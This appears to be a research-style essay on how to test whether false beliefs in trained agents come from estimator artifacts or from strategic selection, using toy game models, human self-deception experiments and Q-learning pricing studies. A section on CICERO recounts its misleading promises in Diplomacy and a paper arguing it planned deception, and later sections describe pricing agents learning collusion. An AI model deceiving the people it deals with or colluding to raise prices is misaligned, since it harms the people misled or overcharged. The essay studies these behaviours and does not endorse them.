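The experimenter therefore has to repeat the whole process, including selection, with many random seeds in each group. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 new guards ended up valuing fighting at 1.5. If developers keep the top 10, all the survivors should have the false belief when live rivals recognise them, and none should in a yoked group that faces regular attacks. If the learning rule pushes every guard toward 1.5, the survivors in both groups will have the false belief, because there are no accurate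 guards to select.

Repeating only the learning would miss this difference because about 20 guards in each group would have the false belief before selection. Similarly, retraining a pricing algorithm by itself shows what its learning rule does without competitors, but not which algorithms a firm would keep once competitors could respond.

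## Testing by changing the strategic payoffs

In the third test, the experimenter changes what the agent gains when others respond to its belief, but keeps its evidence the same. If training or competition selected the belief, it should shift in the direction and by roughly the amount expected from the new payoffs. An estimator artifact should not change.

In the guard's game, suppose rivals recognise the mistaken guard 60 per cent of the time. It then averages 0.6 times the position's value, while the accurate guard gets 1 point. When the position is worth 2 points, the mistaken guard outscores the accurate one by 1.2 to 1. If the experimenter lowers the position's value to 1.5, the mistaken guard averages only 0.9, so developers who keep the top scorers should now discard it. A fight earns 0 in both versions, so a learning rule that overrates fighting should still overrate it.

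### A bonus that reverses the error

The prediction is sharper in the Cournot market, where a firm that underestimates the slope of demand gains because its rival recognises the error and produces less.

Suppose the experimenter adds $t$ points to the firm's score for every unit the rival makes. (He and Libgober's example doesn't include this bonus.) The firm's best reply to any given rival output stays the same, because the bonus doesn't depend directly on the firm's own output. Prices also follow the same rule as before, so the firm learns the same things from them. But if the bonus is large enough, the firm does better when the rival expands.

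If the firm makes $a$ units and the rival recognises it, the rival makes $(12-a)/2$, and the firm's score is

$$\frac{a(12-a)}{2} + \frac{t(12-a)}{2} = \frac{(12-a)(a+t)}{2}$$

This is highest at $a = 6 - t/2$. The earlier formula for a recognised firm's output then gives the belief that leads to that output:

| Bonus $t$ | Best output | Believed slope that produces it | Score with that belief | Score with the true slope |
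|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 (true) | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 48 |

Below a bonus of 4, selection favours firms that underestimate the slope. Above 4, it favours firms that overestimate it.

A reversal like this is the strongest result the test can give, because most artifacts push estimates in the same direction whatever the payoff. For example, the largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average whatever bonus the experimenter pays. An artifact could produce the pattern in the table only if it changed sign near a bonus of 4. A distortion that only grows with the payoff is a weaker result, because larger payoffs have side effects that can also enlarge an artifact. Heller and Winter's sign predictions for different types of game suggest other reversals to test, but switching games usually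 changes the evidence too.

### The closest experiment, on people

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's idea that people overrate themselves in order to convince others. They gave 288 people a ten-minute intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of the three others in their group. A random half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they were in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later be the interviewers, didn't yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two.

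Schwardmann and van der Weele paid participants for accuracy. Each participant named the probability $p$ at which a lottery for €3 would be as attractive as getting €3 for being in the top two on the test. A computer then drew a probability at random. If the draw was above $p$, the participant played a lottery with that chance of winning €3. Otherwise, the participant got €3 only if they were in the top two. Overstating $p$ sometimes means giving up a lottery with better odds, so an honest report earns the most on average. But if all draws are equally likely, overstating $p$ by $\delta$ costs only $\delta^2/2$ of the prize on average, which is about a quarter of a cent for 4 percentage points.

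The informed participants gave themselves a 62.0 per cent chance on average and the uninformed 57.8 per cent, a difference of 4.2 points (p = 0.049). Without one uninformed participant who answered 5 per cent, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. But a follow-up with 400 new people, 100 of whom were informed, found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent (p = 0.006). Across both experiments, the informed participants were about 6 points more confident, or 0.3 standard deviations.

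In the first experiment, each participant then saw a ball whose colour correctly indicated their result 75 per cent of the time. Average confidence fell to 58.3 per cent in the informed group and 54.7 in the other. The gap had hardly shrunk, but it was no longer significant (p = 0.21) because the feedback had spread out the beliefs in both groups. Perfect reasoners would have ended up with a similar gap. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 62 per cent moves to 83 after good news and 35 after bad, while someone who starts at 57.8 moves to 80 or 31. Good and bad news were equally likely overall, so the averages would be about 59 and 56. Because one noisy signal was too weak to close the gap, the remaining difference does not show that the informed group resisted evidence.

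The feedback also let Schwardmann and van der Weele test whether confidence improves the interviewer's rating. Among contestants with equally good results, only chance decided who got good news, so any effect of the news on the interviews had to come from confidence. Each contestant told the interviewer, in a single sentence, their probability of being in the top two, and most stated a higher probability than they privately believed. An extra point of private confidence raised the interviewer's rating by 0.32 points, and by 0.29 when Schwardmann and van der Weele held the stated probability constant, so some of the benefit seems to come from the contestant's manner. The overall benefit is modest, since at 0.32 per point, 4.2 points of extra confidence would add only 1.3 points to the rating.

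The follow-up did not show the advantage directly. The informed contestants did no better than the uninformed ones, who learned about the interviews shortly before they began, and the difference in confidence had nearly vanished by the end. Schwardmann and van der Weele also paid participants to predict how much confidence helped in interviews. Being informed had a larger effect on those who expected confidence to help more, which hints at motive, though this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. There was no sign that participants had inflated their private answers to look consistent to the experimenter.

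### Why random assignment matters

Both groups in the first experiment averaged well above 50 per cent, although only half the participants can be in the top two. That alone doesn't establish a bias. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, who showed in 2011 that people can appear overconfident after an easy task even if they reason correctly from their own experience of it.

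An invented example shows how. A test is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the people taking it can't tell which. If it is easy, everyone in the top half feels that it went well, and so does half of the bottom half. If it is hard, only half of the top half feels that way. By Bayes' rule, people who feel that it went well should put their chance of being in the top half at 75 per cent, and the others should put it at 25. When the test happens to be easy, three quarters of the people feel good about it, and the average belief is

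$$0.75 \times 75\% + 0.25 \times 25\% = 62.5\%$$

Nobody has reasoned badly. The average would be 37.5 per cent on a hard test, so these errors cancel out over many tests.

Random assignment answers this objection because both groups took the same test before either heard about interviews. An easy test would raise both averages equally. Learning about an interview gives participants no information about how well they did, so a rational participant has no reason to become more confident. The obvious explanation for the difference between the groups is therefore the chance to earn money by persuading someone.

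The objection still limits what we can conclude from the averages. In the invented example, the evidence supports 62.5 per cent confidence, so a group that averaged 57.8 per cent would be underconfident. Random assignment shows that the payoff moved beliefs, but not how much of either group's confidence was justified. With an AI agent, an experimenter can overcome this limit by running the same action many times to measure its true value.

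### Essays, debates and a rival explanation

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave about 600 online participants a 30-question general-knowledge test, then had them estimate their own scores, with a reward for accuracy. Half wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well before making their estimates. The other half made their estimates first, without knowing that they would have to write the essay.

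On average, the persuaders underestimated their scores by 0.60 questions and the others by 1.42 (p = 0.002 for the difference). The incentive to persuade made their estimates both more flattering and more accurate. On a second question, about rank, both groups rated themselves too high, and the persuaders overshot by 4 percentage points more. Whether the incentive helped or hurt accuracy thus depended on the direction of the original error, so the payoff test has to track how a belief moves and not just how wrong it is. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 students, the persuaders overestimated their scores by 1.26 questions, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.56. Soldà and colleagues report what they call only suggestive evidence that the extra confidence made people more persuasive.

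Debating competitions come closer to reversing the incentives. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied tournaments that randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of debate. It also persisted when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger, so weak penalties for exaggeration are unlikely to explain it.

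Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the beliefs of 473 debaters and confirmed the main result. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to support a motion rated favourable facts 7.2 points more probable than debaters assigned to oppose it. Compared with before assignment, supporters' ratings had risen by 9.3 points. Opponents' ratings had also risen, by 1.5 points, which may be chance. Preparing for the debate may have made everyone about 5 points more favourable, with the assigned side then adding or subtracting about 4. Alternatively, people may talk themselves into beliefs but not out of them. Testing a group that prepared without knowing its side could distinguish between these explanations.

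A rival explanation for these results is that people who have to argue for a motion look for reasons in its favour, and may end up convinced even if conviction brings no advantage. *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (Zhang and Rand, 2024) tests this by comparing people paid for persuading others with people paid only for summarising the arguments for one side. If summarising shifts beliefs as much as persuading does, the shift needs no strategic explanation. In *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, Zhang and Rand (2025) reject the inference from self-persuasion to self-deception. Their objection applies most clearly to the debaters and essay writers. The contestants in the interview experiment had not yet argued for anything when they stated their beliefs, although some may have started rehearsing.

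### The same test on trained agents

In the proposed test, the experimenter starts several populations of firms with a range of believed slopes, gives each population a different bonus, and lets rivals recognise the firms and adapt to them. After each round of play, high-scoring firms replace low-scoring ones. If selection is strategic, the population with no bonus should end near a believed slope of 0.5, and the one with a bonus of 6 near 1.5.

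The bonus should count only toward the score that decides which firms survive. If it also entered the rewards the firms learn from, it could change their estimates directly. Keeping the score separate from the rewards is easy with population-based training, where the developer chooses the score, but harder when a single reward drives both learning and selection.

The experimenter reads the belief from a saved copy of the agent after play has stopped. Rivals should recognise the agent's type during play but never see this reading. Schwardmann and van der Weele needed secrecy and payments to approximate this with people. If the experimenter can only question the agent, the result is a report of the belief, which may itself change with the payoffs.

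Each bonus should also be tested in a population where rivals can't recognise the firms' types. If mistaken firms are rare there, the rival makes 4 units whichever firm it faces, and each firm collects the same $4t$ in bonuses, so firms that believe the true slope should win at every bonus. If beliefs still change with the bonus in these populations, something other than the rival is causing the change.

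One run of training and selection counts as one observation, however many firms it contains, because firms in the same run compete with each other and may descend from the same survivors. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per bonus is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the predicted shift and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the 5 per cent significance level. If runs vary by 0.3, distinguishing a slope of 0.5 from 0.7 takes about 36 runs per bonus. Distinguishing 0.5 from 1.5 takes only a handful, so it pays to compare bonuses that are far apart. By the same rule, the first interview experiment would have needed about 300 people per group to detect its 4.2 points reliably, and it had 144.

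### Side effects of changing the payoffs

In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, the highest estimate was too high by 1.54 on average. If an experimenter multiplies every reward by ten, the noise also grows tenfold, and the average error rises to 15.4. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change which agent scores highest, so selection favours false beliefs no more than before, and the larger error shouldn't be mistaken for a response to incentives. The experimenter should therefore divide each gap by the standard deviation of the returns, which gives the same ratio before and after the rewards are multiplied, and should vary some payoffs relative to others.

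Some agents don't register a change in payoffs. For example, the reward clipping commonly used for Atari agents would turn payoffs of 2 and 4 into 1.

Payoffs also influence which actions an agent tries, and so what data it collects. Many learners pick actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between their estimated values. Under softmax, a common rule of this kind, an agent choosing between actions it values at 2 and 1 picks the lower-valued one with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27 per cent of the time. If all values are ten times as large and the rule's other settings stay the same, the probability is $1/(1+e^{10})$, or about once in 22,000 choices. An old error about the lower-valued action could then survive because the agent has almost stopped trying it.

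Soldà and colleagues observed a human version of this. They let some participants pick ten test questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. In the online data, the persuaders had answered 80 per cent of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for those who were first paid for accuracy. Surprisingly, the persuaders' choices were representative of their overall scores, while the other group had sought out its mistakes. In the combined online and laboratory data, the order of the tasks no longer had a significant effect on participants' estimates of their scores once Soldà and colleagues accounted for the feedback people received. When the experimenters chose the ten questions for everyone, the persuaders' estimates were still more flattering by 0.67 questions, but that difference wasn't significant either. Much of the incentive's effect may therefore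 have come through the choice of evidence.

With AI agents, the experimenter can fix the share of random actions and have every group learn from the same staged games. If the groups' beliefs then converge, their earlier differences probably came from different data. Even when the bonus affects only the selection score, the groups' data can start to differ after a few rounds, because surviving firms of different types provoke different behaviour from their rivals.

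### Payoffs in training and payoffs at test time

The people in these experiments adjusted their beliefs within minutes of learning about a new payoff, but a trained agent may be unable to do that. As in the second test, a frozen guard would keep valuing fighting at 1.5 whatever the new payoff, so the experimenter has to change the payoff during training and repeat the selection. For the same reason, offering a language model a reward in its prompt tests how it reacts to the offer, not how training shaped its belief.

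Schwardmann and van der Weele recognised a similar gap in their own test. According to Trivers's theory, natural selection gave people a capacity for self-deception, but this doesn't imply that they use it only when they see an opportunity to benefit. In a possible example from their data, participants who scored high on a dominance questionnaire were more confident in general, but news of the interviews affected their confidence less. The estimated effect was 12.5 points for the least dominant people and about −2 for the most dominant, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Someone who is confident in every situation shows no response to a new payoff, even if past payoffs caused that confidence.

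An agent can learn to adjust its belief at test time if its training covers many payoffs and its input includes the current one. A firm trained with bonuses of both 0 and 6 might come to act on a slope of 0.5 when the bonus is 0 and 1.5 when it is 6. Changing the displayed bonus would then immediately change its belief. But a network could also link bonus and belief by accident, for instance if the markets with large bonuses in its training happened to have steeper demand. Assigning bonuses to markets at random during training prevents this.

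## Borderline cases and how to read the three tests together

Some errors fit neither definition cleanly, such as one that raises an agent's score even though no other agent responds to it. Others fit both, such as one that begins as an artifact and survives for strategic reasons.

### Errors that help without an audience

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can keep choosing a worse action. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and both estimates start at 0. The agent tries the first action, its estimate rises to 0.1, and the agent never tries the second.

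Suppose both estimates start at 5. One try lowers the first action's estimate to 4.6, so the second action looks better. The agent switches between the two as their estimates fall. After 14 tries of the first action, its estimate is 1.92, while the second's can't fall below 2, so the agent settles on the second. The false starting values have led the agent to the better action, but they also leave a permanent error, because the agent never tries the first action again and so never learns that it is worth only 1.

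*Exploration and Exploitation*, a textbook chapter, describes the drawbacks of these optimistic starting values. An agent can go on overrating actions for a long time without evidence that they are good. If rewards are noisy, bad luck can also push a good action's estimate so low that the agent never tries it again. Alternatively, the agent can add a separate bonus to each estimate, larger for actions it has seldom tried, and pick the action with the highest total. This also encourages exploration but keeps the optimism out of the estimate itself.

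Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober proved that no wrong model can outperform the correct one when an agent's payoff doesn't depend on others. Optimistic starting values help an agent that is still learning, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which compares agents whose beliefs have settled.

Whether a given bias helps depends on the environment. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a small problem. The agent can go right and end with a reward of 0, or go left and choose among eight actions. Each of the eight gives an average reward of $\mu$, plus or minus random noise of up to 1. Overestimation draws the agent left, because the largest of eight noisy estimates tends to be well above $\mu$. When $\mu$ was positive, this bias helped Q-learning find the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning underestimated the left side so much that it settled on a worse policy.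 When $\mu$ was negative, all the methods found the best policy, but double Q-learning was fastest.

Lan and colleagues also designed a method with adjustable bias. It keeps $N$ estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and then uses the highest of these in the target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i \le N} Q^i(s',a')$$

With $N = 1$, this is ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and the $M$ actions in the next state are equally good. The target's average error is then

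$$\gamma\tau\left(1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k + 1/N}\right)$$

For eight actions, this is $0.78\gamma\tau$ with one estimate, $0.40\gamma\tau$ with two and $0.13\gamma\tau$ with three. With four it becomes slightly negative, at $-0.06\gamma\tau$, and with eight it is $-0.44\gamma\tau$. (If the estimates have to share a fixed amount of data, $\tau$ also grows with $N$.)

Lan and colleagues tried values of $N$ from 2 to 9 in seven benchmark games and reported the learning curves for the best settings. Choosing $N$ this way selects by payoff and can favour a biased estimator even though no other agent responds to the bias.

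Developers of robot-control agents often bias value estimates downward on purpose by building a pessimistic critic, a value network that uses the lower of two estimates or subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. According to *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a moderate penalty offsets overestimation, but an excessive one can reverse the ranking of two actions and discourage exploration. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) found that the best bias varied between simulated robot tasks and that overestimation sometimes coincided with higher returns.

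Pessimism can also arise by accident. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that agents underestimated values and explored less when the network that chose their actions was smaller. It proposes making the critic more optimistic to correct this.

In the first test, changing the estimator changes all of these errors, as it would any artifact. But if developers keep choosing agents by score, a helpful error can return, as a strategically selected one would. The second test distinguishes the helpful error from a strategically selected one, because the helpful error persists against yoked opponents and still raises the score.

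In the third test, the error should not respond to strategic payoffs, but it may respond to other payoffs. In Lan and colleagues' problem, raising $\mu$ from negative to positive would favour an optimistic estimator over a pessimistic one. An experimenter who changed this payoff could mistake the result for strategic selection, even though the problem contains only one agent.

### Artifacts kept by selection

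In the earlier example of 100 new guards, 20 came to value fighting at 1.5, and all 10 that the developers kept were among them. The learning rule and data produced the error, which then survived because of the rivals' responses. It is therefore both an estimator artifact, which is defined by what produces an error, and a strategically selected false belief, which is defined by what keeps it.

If the developers train new guards with an accurate learning rule, the error disappears, and selection can't restore it because no guard has it. But if guards with the old rule also compete, they win and the error returns. In the second test, selection removes the error from the yoked group.

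The third test gives a different result for the guards in the earlier example than for the Cournot market, where the selected slope shifted with each change in the bonus. Lowering the position's value from 2 to 1.5 eliminated the mistaken guards. Raising it to 4 would keep them, but would not produce guards that value fighting at 3. The payoff determines whether guards with the error survive, but the size of the error depends on the learning rule and the data.

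An estimator artifact can become hard to distinguish from a selected false belief if selection also acts on the learning rule, as it can in population-based training. Over many rounds, selection could adjust the size of the error to suit the payoff until the final agents show no sign that the error began as an accident. The experimenter would then need copies of the agents saved early in training to discover its origin.

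### CICERO's promises

Meta built the program CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, without binding promises, and then all move at once. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 online games, where it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

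One claim on AI safety forums is that CICERO misled people because it predicted that it would act more cooperatively than it did. On this account, its messages matched its predictions, but it attacked its allies when its plans changed. The false predictions supposedly survived because they made the messages more effective. If that is right, CICERO had a strategically selected distortion.

Bakhtin and colleagues' description of CICERO makes the first part of this claim plausible. A planning module predicts what the other players will do and chooses CICERO's moves. A language model then writes messages based on an "intent", a set of moves for CICERO and the recipient. For the current turn, CICERO's part of the intent is the move it plans to make. But CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. A promise can therefore match the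 plan when CICERO sends it and be false by the end of the turn.

The intent's moves for later turns come from a model that imitates human players, and the planner may eventually choose different moves. The training labels could also have made these forecasts too cooperative. Bakhtin and colleagues labeled human messages with intended moves using a model trained on turns in which players seemed truthful. They also added messages suggesting that the two players had reached an agreement.

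The second part of the claim, about selection, has less support. CICERO's language model learned to imitate human messages. The reinforcement learning that trained the planner's value estimates did not simulate conversations, so neither process could reward a false forecast for its effect on other players. If the forecasts were too cooperative, the most likely cause is the data and labels, which would make the error an artifact.

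Other players' expected responses did affect which messages CICERO sent, because a filter rejected messages that it predicted would lower the value of CICERO's planned move. But the filter only selected among messages and didn't change the forecasting model. The developers might also have kept a design because it did well against people, though the paper doesn't describe them choosing the forecasting model this way.

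It is also debatable whether these forecasts count as beliefs. They influence what CICERO writes, but the planner doesn't use them directly to choose moves. They can affect its moves only indirectly, because the planner slightly favours moves that fit the conversation.

Even so, CICERO's design could make a false forecast valuable. Its developers tied its messages to its intents, so a false forecast could let it make misleading promises that an accurate forecast would not have allowed.

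Some of CICERO's misleading messages were probably just mistakes by its language model. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93 per cent of the model's unfiltered messages consistent with CICERO's plan. In a separate test, a filter caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) argues instead that CICERO planned its deception. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England it would defend the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't just have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England.

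But the messages alone don't show which intents produced them. If the invasion was planned for a later turn, the promise to England could have come from the imitation model. That would still be deception under Park and colleagues' definition, which covers systematically creating false beliefs in others for a purpose other than truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies CICERO by its effect on other players. Neither classification depends on whether CICERO accurately forecast its own moves.

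Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between CICERO and people and used software to detect broken commitments. It flagged 0.76 per cent of CICERO's messages to people, 1.2 per cent of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flags were correct. The software compared promised moves only with the orders for the same turn, so it could miss an alliance that CICERO broke several turns later. The forum claim is most plausible for promises that span several turns.

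In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play each other, with only three of the seven able to send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that determine the winner, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. This suggests that CICERO had little to gain from misleading messages, although people may not respond to promises the way copies of CICERO do.

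A decisive test would need CICERO's internal records and a modified version of the program. The experimenter would first check whether the forecasts are too cooperative. Each forecast, called an intent, represents what the players are likely to do if they exchange no more messages. The experimenter would therefore save the game after each message, let CICERO's planner continue without more messages, and compare its moves with the forecast. If the forecasts included an attack on the recipient in 5 per cent of cases but the planner attacked in 20 per cent (invented numbers), the forecasts would understate attacks by 15 percentage points.

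The experimenter would then build a second version that gets its forecasts by running the planner forward but is otherwise identical. Both versions would play against people who read their messages and against scripted opponents who ignore them. If the false forecasts have a strategic advantage, the original version should outscore the second against the people but not against the scripts.

That result would show that the false forecasts raise the agent's score, but not that selection preserved them. The experimenter would test selection by repeating the development process with both versions as candidates and keeping the higher scorer. If selection preserved the false forecasts, they should survive when other players respond to messages and lose their advantage when other players ignore messages. They should also become more common when the rules make an ally's support more valuable. If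 replacing the imitation model removes the error, and neither the opponents nor the payoffs affect which version survives, the error is an ordinary artifact.

### Comparing the results of the three tests

The table gives the expected results when the experimenter repeats both training and selection under each new condition.

| Explanation | Change the data or estimator | Prevent others from responding | Change the strategic payoff |
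|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact of sampling noise | Shrinks and stays small | Stays | Stays |
| Artifact of a misspecified model | Survives more of the same data but changes with the model | Stays | Stays |
| Error that helps without an audience | Changes, but can return under selection | Stays and still raises the score | Stays, but may respond to other payoffs |
| Artifact kept by strategic selection | Disappears, but returns if the old estimator competes | Disappears if some agents lack the error | Becomes more or less common but stays the same size |
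| Other strategically selected distortion | May shrink, but returns under selection | Disappears | Shifts as the payoffs predict |
| Misleading report with an accurate belief | Belief stays accurate | Belief stays accurate, but the report may change | Belief stays accurate, but the report may change |

Conflicting results can reveal a problem with an experiment. Suppose a distortion disappears against yoked opponents but doesn't respond to the strategic payoff. The recording may have changed the agent's data, or the change in payoff may have been too small to affect which agents survived. If the distortion responds to the payoff but persists against yoked opponents, the new payoff may have changed which actions the agent tried.

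Agreement between the tests is also weaker evidence if they share a source of error. For example, if the experimenter mismeasured the true value of fighting, the mistake will affect all three tests. Multiplying the odds from each test as if the tests were independent would then overstate the evidence.

### A two-by-two example

One experiment can combine the first two tests. The experimenter trains some populations with a single estimator, which takes the highest of one set of estimates, and others with a double estimator. Half of each group faces responsive opponents and half faces yoked ones. The numbers below are invented. Each is the average distortion among surviving agents over many runs.

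| | Responsive opponents | Yoked opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimator | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Double estimator | 0.3 | 0 |

Write $y_{SR}$ for the single estimator with responsive opponents, $y_{SY}$ for the single estimator with yoked opponents, and $y_{DR}$ and $y_{DY}$ for the double estimator. The parts are

$$\text{artifact} = y_{SY} - y_{DY} = 1.5 - 0 = 1.5$$

$$\text{strategic} = y_{DR} - y_{DY} = 0.3 - 0 = 0.3$$

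$$\text{interaction} = y_{SR} - y_{SY} - y_{DR} + y_{DY} = 1.8 - 1.5 - 0.3 + 0 = 0$$

Together with $y_{DY}$, which is 0 here, they add up to the total distortion of 1.8. A nonzero $y_{DY}$ would mean that neither the choice of estimator nor the opponents' responses explained some of the error. That error could come, for example, from a misspecified model that both estimators share.

An interaction of zero means the opponents' responses add 0.3 to the distortion whichever estimator the agent uses. If the total were 2.4 instead of 1.8, the interaction would be 0.6. Responsive opponents would add 0.9 with a single estimator but 0.3 with a double one, perhaps because the single estimator produces more large errors for selection to act on.

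The 100 guards are an extreme case. Their error remains only with both the original learning rule and responsive rivals, so the other three averages are 0 and the whole 1.5 is interaction. This error can't be divided into an artifact part and a strategic part, because removing either cause eliminates all of it.

The interaction can also be negative. In the Cournot market, a recognised firm earns more with a believed slope of 0.5 than with one of 0.25, so selection can favour a moderate error over a large one. Suppose the single estimator produces a distortion of 1.5 against yoked opponents, but 0.3 is the most profitable size against responsive opponents. Selection might then reduce the distortion to 0.3. If the double estimator also ended at 0.3 against responsive opponents, and at 0 against yoked ones, the interaction would be $0.3 - 1.5 - 0.3 + 0 = -1.5$.

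The interaction takes more runs to estimate than either of the other parts because its estimate combines four averages instead of two. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 and each condition has 25 runs, the standard error is 0.14 for the artifact and strategic parts but 0.20 for the interaction. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with a true interaction anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4, a range wider than the strategic part itself.

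The third test can check this division by repeating all four conditions with a different strategic payoff and the same evidence. In the original example, only the 0.3 should change. If the 1.5 changes too, the new payoff has probably altered the agents' data or favoured an error that helps them even when they have no audience.

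## Pricing algorithms: learning failure or strategy?

Economists have studied pricing programs with experiments much like the three tests. When two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, they often end up charging more than the competitive price, at which neither seller could raise its immediate profit by changing its own price. Some economists conclude that the programs learned to punish price cuts, so undercutting doesn't pay. Others think undercutting would pay and the programs failed to learn this.

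The two accounts differ on whether the pricing programs have a false belief. On both accounts, each program stores a lower Q-value for undercutting its rival than for keeping its price high. This ranking is correct if the rival would retaliate hard enough to make undercutting less profitable overall. Otherwise it is wrong, and the error comes from how the program learned. Neither account involves a strategically selected false belief, because that would require training to have kept the belief for its effect on the rival's behavior.

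### The forced-deviation test

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. At the competitive price of about 1.47, each seller earns 0.22 per period. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, which maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.34.

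Each program stores both prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs and 15 prices it can choose in response, so its table holds 3,375 estimates. The programs start by choosing prices at random and explore less as training goes on. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. On average, the programs captured 70 to 90 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

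Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a threat of punishment. To look for such a threat, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs follow their learned strategies again.

Suppose both algorithms charge 1.78, a common outcome, and earn 0.323 each. If one is forced to cut its price to 1.58, its profit rises to 0.355 for one period. The rival then typically cuts to about 1.54, and the first algorithm charges about the same, so each earns 0.25. That one period of punishment costs the first algorithm 0.073, more than twice the 0.032 it gained. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and in more than 95 per cent of cases the forced cut lowered the first algorithm's total discounted profit.

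After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs went below that price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

Critics answer that the same pattern can arise without a punishment scheme. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs also start a price war after a forced price increase. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) confirmed this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* with 1,024 trained pairs. When they forced one program up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. In a later note, Calvano and colleagues reply that some textbook punishment strategies also react to price increases, though they find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

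The recovery is also weak evidence. Once learning stops, each of the 225 price pairs leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The same property appeared in 92 per cent of the original study's runs, but was interpreted there as a readiness to restart cooperation. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies which are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can pass the forced-deviation test, and den Boer and colleagues concluded that a proper test must check every possible deviation.

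The dispute is still open. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) relies on the 2020 results to treat the learned strategies as an implicit punishment code, and proposes to prevent collusion by dismantling that code. This would work only if the punishment keeps prices high.

### Changing how the programs learn

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the first test by changing how the programs explore. Their two sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make, and buyers would pay up to 2, which was also the monopoly price. The cheaper seller got every buyer. If both charge 1.9, they split the buyers and earn 0.45 each, but a seller that cuts to 1.8 earns 0.8. The programs chose among 15 equally spaced prices, and each setting had 1,000 runs.

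Some programs explored by choosing prices at random. Others always chose the price with the highest estimated value and explored only because their starting estimates were optimistic. Without memory, neither kind can punish a rival, and the only equilibrium is the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. The programs that explored at random ended at that price, while the optimistic ones ended well above cost. Optimistic programs with a memory also ended with high prices when they placed almost no weight on the future, so the threat of punishment could hardly have mattered to them. These high prices are artifacts, since they disappear when the method of exploration changes.

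Programs that explored at random earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit when they had memory and enough patience. Forced price cuts led to punishment in these runs, but not in the optimistic runs without memory or patience. Calvano and colleagues call the collusion in the first set of runs genuine and that in the second spurious.

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already found spurious collusion in programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged. They also tried programs that update the estimates for all prices, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. These programs ended close to the lowest price. Calvano and colleagues object that this method needs information about the market that a seller may lack. They add that even these programs learned genuine collusion where it was feasible, which suggests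 that a better estimator removes only some of the high prices.

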